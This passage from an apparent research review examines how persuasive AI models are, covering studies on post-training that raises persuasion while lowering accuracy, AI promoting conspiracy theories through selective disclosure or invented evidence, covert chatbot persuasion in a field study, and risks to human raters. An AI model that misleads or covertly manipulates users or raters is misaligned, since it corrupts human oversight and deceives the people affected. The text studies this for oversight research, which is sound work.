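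Post-training, the final stage of training, can make a model considerably more persuasive without making it larger. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change someone's view, then had the first model write at least 12 replies at each turn and send the one predicted to be most persuasive. This raised the persuasive effect of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older GPT-4o. It added only about 0.6 points on average to models from the leading developers.

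Personalization made little difference, adding an average of 0.43 points across all versions of the test. In one version, the model received the person's initial opinion and their written reasons for it. The small effect counts against the idea that an assistant gains much from learning what a rater thinks, although every model could still respond to doubts that people raised during the conversation.

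The changes that made models more persuasive often made them less accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its accuracy was also 12.5 percentage points lower than that of the older, less persuasive version. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

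False claims don't seem to be what persuaded people. When the researchers told a large Llama model to invent information, it made somewhat more false claims but was no more persuasive. The simplest explanation for the false claims is that a model pushed to produce many facts runs out of good ones.

These results complicate the argument about raters, which depends on assistants becoming more accurate as they become more persuasive. In this study, larger models with the same chat training did make more accurate claims. But post-training could also produce an assistant that is more persuasive and less accurate than the one it replaced. Raters would then face more errors, and those errors would be more convincing.

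The evidence that models are already highly persuasive is stronger than the evidence that they are steadily becoming more so. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven leading models in the same two experiments, with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than ordinary campaign advertisements, with Claude models the most persuasive and Grok the least. A developer's choices matter, so nobody can safely infer a new assistant's persuasiveness from its release date or its scores on other tests.

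### Whether truth has an advantage

In the invented example, persuasion worked equally well for right and wrong answers. If the assistant could overcome weak evidence only when its answer was right, the rater would accept all of its right answers and still reject 70% of its wrong ones. Greater persuasiveness would then only help the rater.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested for such an advantage with 3,996 Americans. Each person described a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. An AI then argued either for or against it, and the researchers measured belief on a 100-point scale before and after. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false.

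The first three experiments used GPT-4o. One used a version whose safeguards the researchers had removed, one used the standard version, and one used the standard version with an instruction to make only accurate and truthful arguments.

| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 |
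| Told to stay accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 |

In the first two rows, the average change did not differ by a statistically significant amount between arguing for the theory and arguing against it, so truth had no advantage on average. Truth did have an advantage among the largest changes. With the safeguards removed, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

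The instruction to stay accurate weakened the false case by almost two-thirds and left the true case about as strong as before. Part of the drop occurred because the model failed to promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, and often argued against it while presenting accurate facts. But even when the model did argue for the theory, it had only 64% of the standard version's effect.

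The remaining 4.6-point rise came from selective disclosure. Most of what the model said in favour of the theories was accurate in all three experiments, but it emphasised suggestive facts and left out their context. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, belief rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

A fourth experiment gave newer models, with their normal safeguards in place, permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly refused or argued against the theories, so belief fell by 14 points when it was supposed to rise. More capable models therefore won't necessarily become better at promoting falsehoods, but developers have to train them not to promote them.

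Refusal and instructions to be accurate help when a model detects that the answer it is defending is false. They help much less when the model doesn't detect the error, because it will then defend the wrong answer even while following the instructions. Raters probably see this second kind of error more often.

After the unrestricted GPT-4o had promoted a theory, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation, so people could still change their minds. But the correction came immediately, from researchers who knew which claims were false, whereas in real rating work someone would first have to find the error.

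### Attention outside the laboratory

Persuasion in experiments may be a poor guide to persuasion in ordinary life. The best evidence for this is a field experiment in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, but later had one openly persuasive conversation.

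Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, equivalent to 21 percentage points.

One conversation could change participants' views a lot, but the hidden version gave the chatbot far less opportunity to persuade them, because they chose what to talk about and many probably seldom mentioned the policy. Kalla concludes that survey experiments likely overstate the danger to democracies, since a chatbot can't force anyone into a debate.

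In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) looked for effects in politics and found almost none. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the US midterm elections of November 2026. Republicans spent about 90% of that, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points. One campaign used chatbots to text voters, and 1.7% of them replied. Only 10% to 20% of those who replied, or at most about one in 300 of the voters contacted, stayed in the conversation for an hour or more.

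The election result is weak evidence, because many things move voters and an advertisement is not a conversation. The response rate is more informative because it shows that most voters ignore the message, whereas people in experiments have agreed to pay attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, likewise argues that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive.

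Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies*, separate these steps, using a distinction from the political scientist John Zaller between receiving a message and accepting it. Roughly, the average effect on a population is

share who receive the message × average effect on those who do.

If a conversation moves participants by an average of 10 points but only 1.7% of people take part, the population average moves by 0.17 points. So the experiments and the field evidence can both be right, since models may be very persuasive in conversations that few people choose to have.

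The effect also weakens over time. In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted their participants again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect on policy attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

### What carries over to raters

None of the experiments in this section studied people whose job was to judge AI outputs, so we can only infer how far the findings apply to raters.

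Avoidance protects raters much less than it protects voters. A rater's employer pays for the conversation, and the rater has to read the replies to give a verdict, so nearly all raters receive the message. Raters also bring the disputed claim to the assistant themselves, so their situation is closer to the open conversation in the field experiment than to the hidden persuasion. Fading doesn't help much either, because a rater records the verdict within minutes and a developer may train on it long after the rater has forgotten the argument.

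An assistant can persuade people without being told to. In *Just the Facts*, an AI that only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, about as much as one instructed to persuade. Those facts were presumably accurate, but an assistant that is sincerely wrong would present false claims in the same way.

On the other hand, raters usually judge narrower questions than whether a policy is wise, which no document can settle. They can often check a date, a quotation or a line of code directly. A long reply gives them more to check, but they need only one decisive source to reject it. Checking protects raters less when a claim is too technical for them to follow even with the source open, and those are the claims they most need an assistant for.

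Experience with AI may also help raters resist persuasion. Costello and colleagues found that frequent AI users were harder to persuade in either direction, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. They also found that arguments for a conspiracy theory had little effect on what people were willing to post publicly, even when their private belief in it rose. If people are more careful with public statements, raters might be more careful with verdicts they know someone will review. This is a guess, though, since people may hold back from posting a conspiracy theory just to avoid embarrassment.

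Employers can also warn and train raters, but warnings have had mixed results. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference, and Jain and colleagues' warnings to their raters did not prevent over-reliance.

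More specific warnings, shown during the conversation, look more promising. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an interface that points out manipulative tactics as they appear. People who used it moved 3.3 points toward the belief the AI was promoting, compared with 15.3 points for people without it. However, the AI was always pushing people in a negative direction, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same labels would make raters reject good answers. People's confidence also rose by about the same amount with and without the labels. If an assistant is honest but mistaken, the interface might have no manipulative tactics to flag.

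An employer can mix in items with known answers and measure directly how often raters accept the assistant's errors. This is the most useful protection, and voters have no equivalent. Estimating that rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 wrong answers. An assistant that is right 95% of the time would make that many errors in about 2,000 ordinary items, and one that is right 98% of the time would take about 5,000 items to do so. As assistants improve, employers will have to collect errors deliberately, and the errors they know about may be easier to catch than the ones they have missed.

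An experiment could test the argument by changing how persuasive an assistant is without changing its answers. Researchers would choose factual questions that raters can't answer alone and set the assistant's verdict on each one in advance, right or wrong. For half the raters, the assistant would send an ordinary reply at each turn. For the other half, it would write a dozen replies defending the same verdict and send the one that a second model predicts will be most convincing, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did with political arguments. All raters would earn a bonus for accuracy, and half of each group would have tools for checking sources.

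Khan and colleagues ran a similar test and found that more persuasive consultants lowered accuracy, but the judge in that test was a model and the consultants were wrong half the time. The new experiment's main result would be how much more the convincing replies raised acceptance of wrong answers than of right ones. Detecting a 10-point difference between those two increases would take roughly 770 verdicts on wrong answers and 770 on right answers in each group, before allowing for repeated verdicts from the same rater.

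If raters' acceptance of wrong answers rose as much as their acceptance of right ones, the argument would hold for raters too. If acceptance of wrong answers rose much less, persuasion would mostly help them reach right answers. If the rise in acceptance of wrong answers disappeared among raters with checking tools, a developer could reasonably release a more persuasive assistant to its raters, provided it gave them those tools and enough time to use them.
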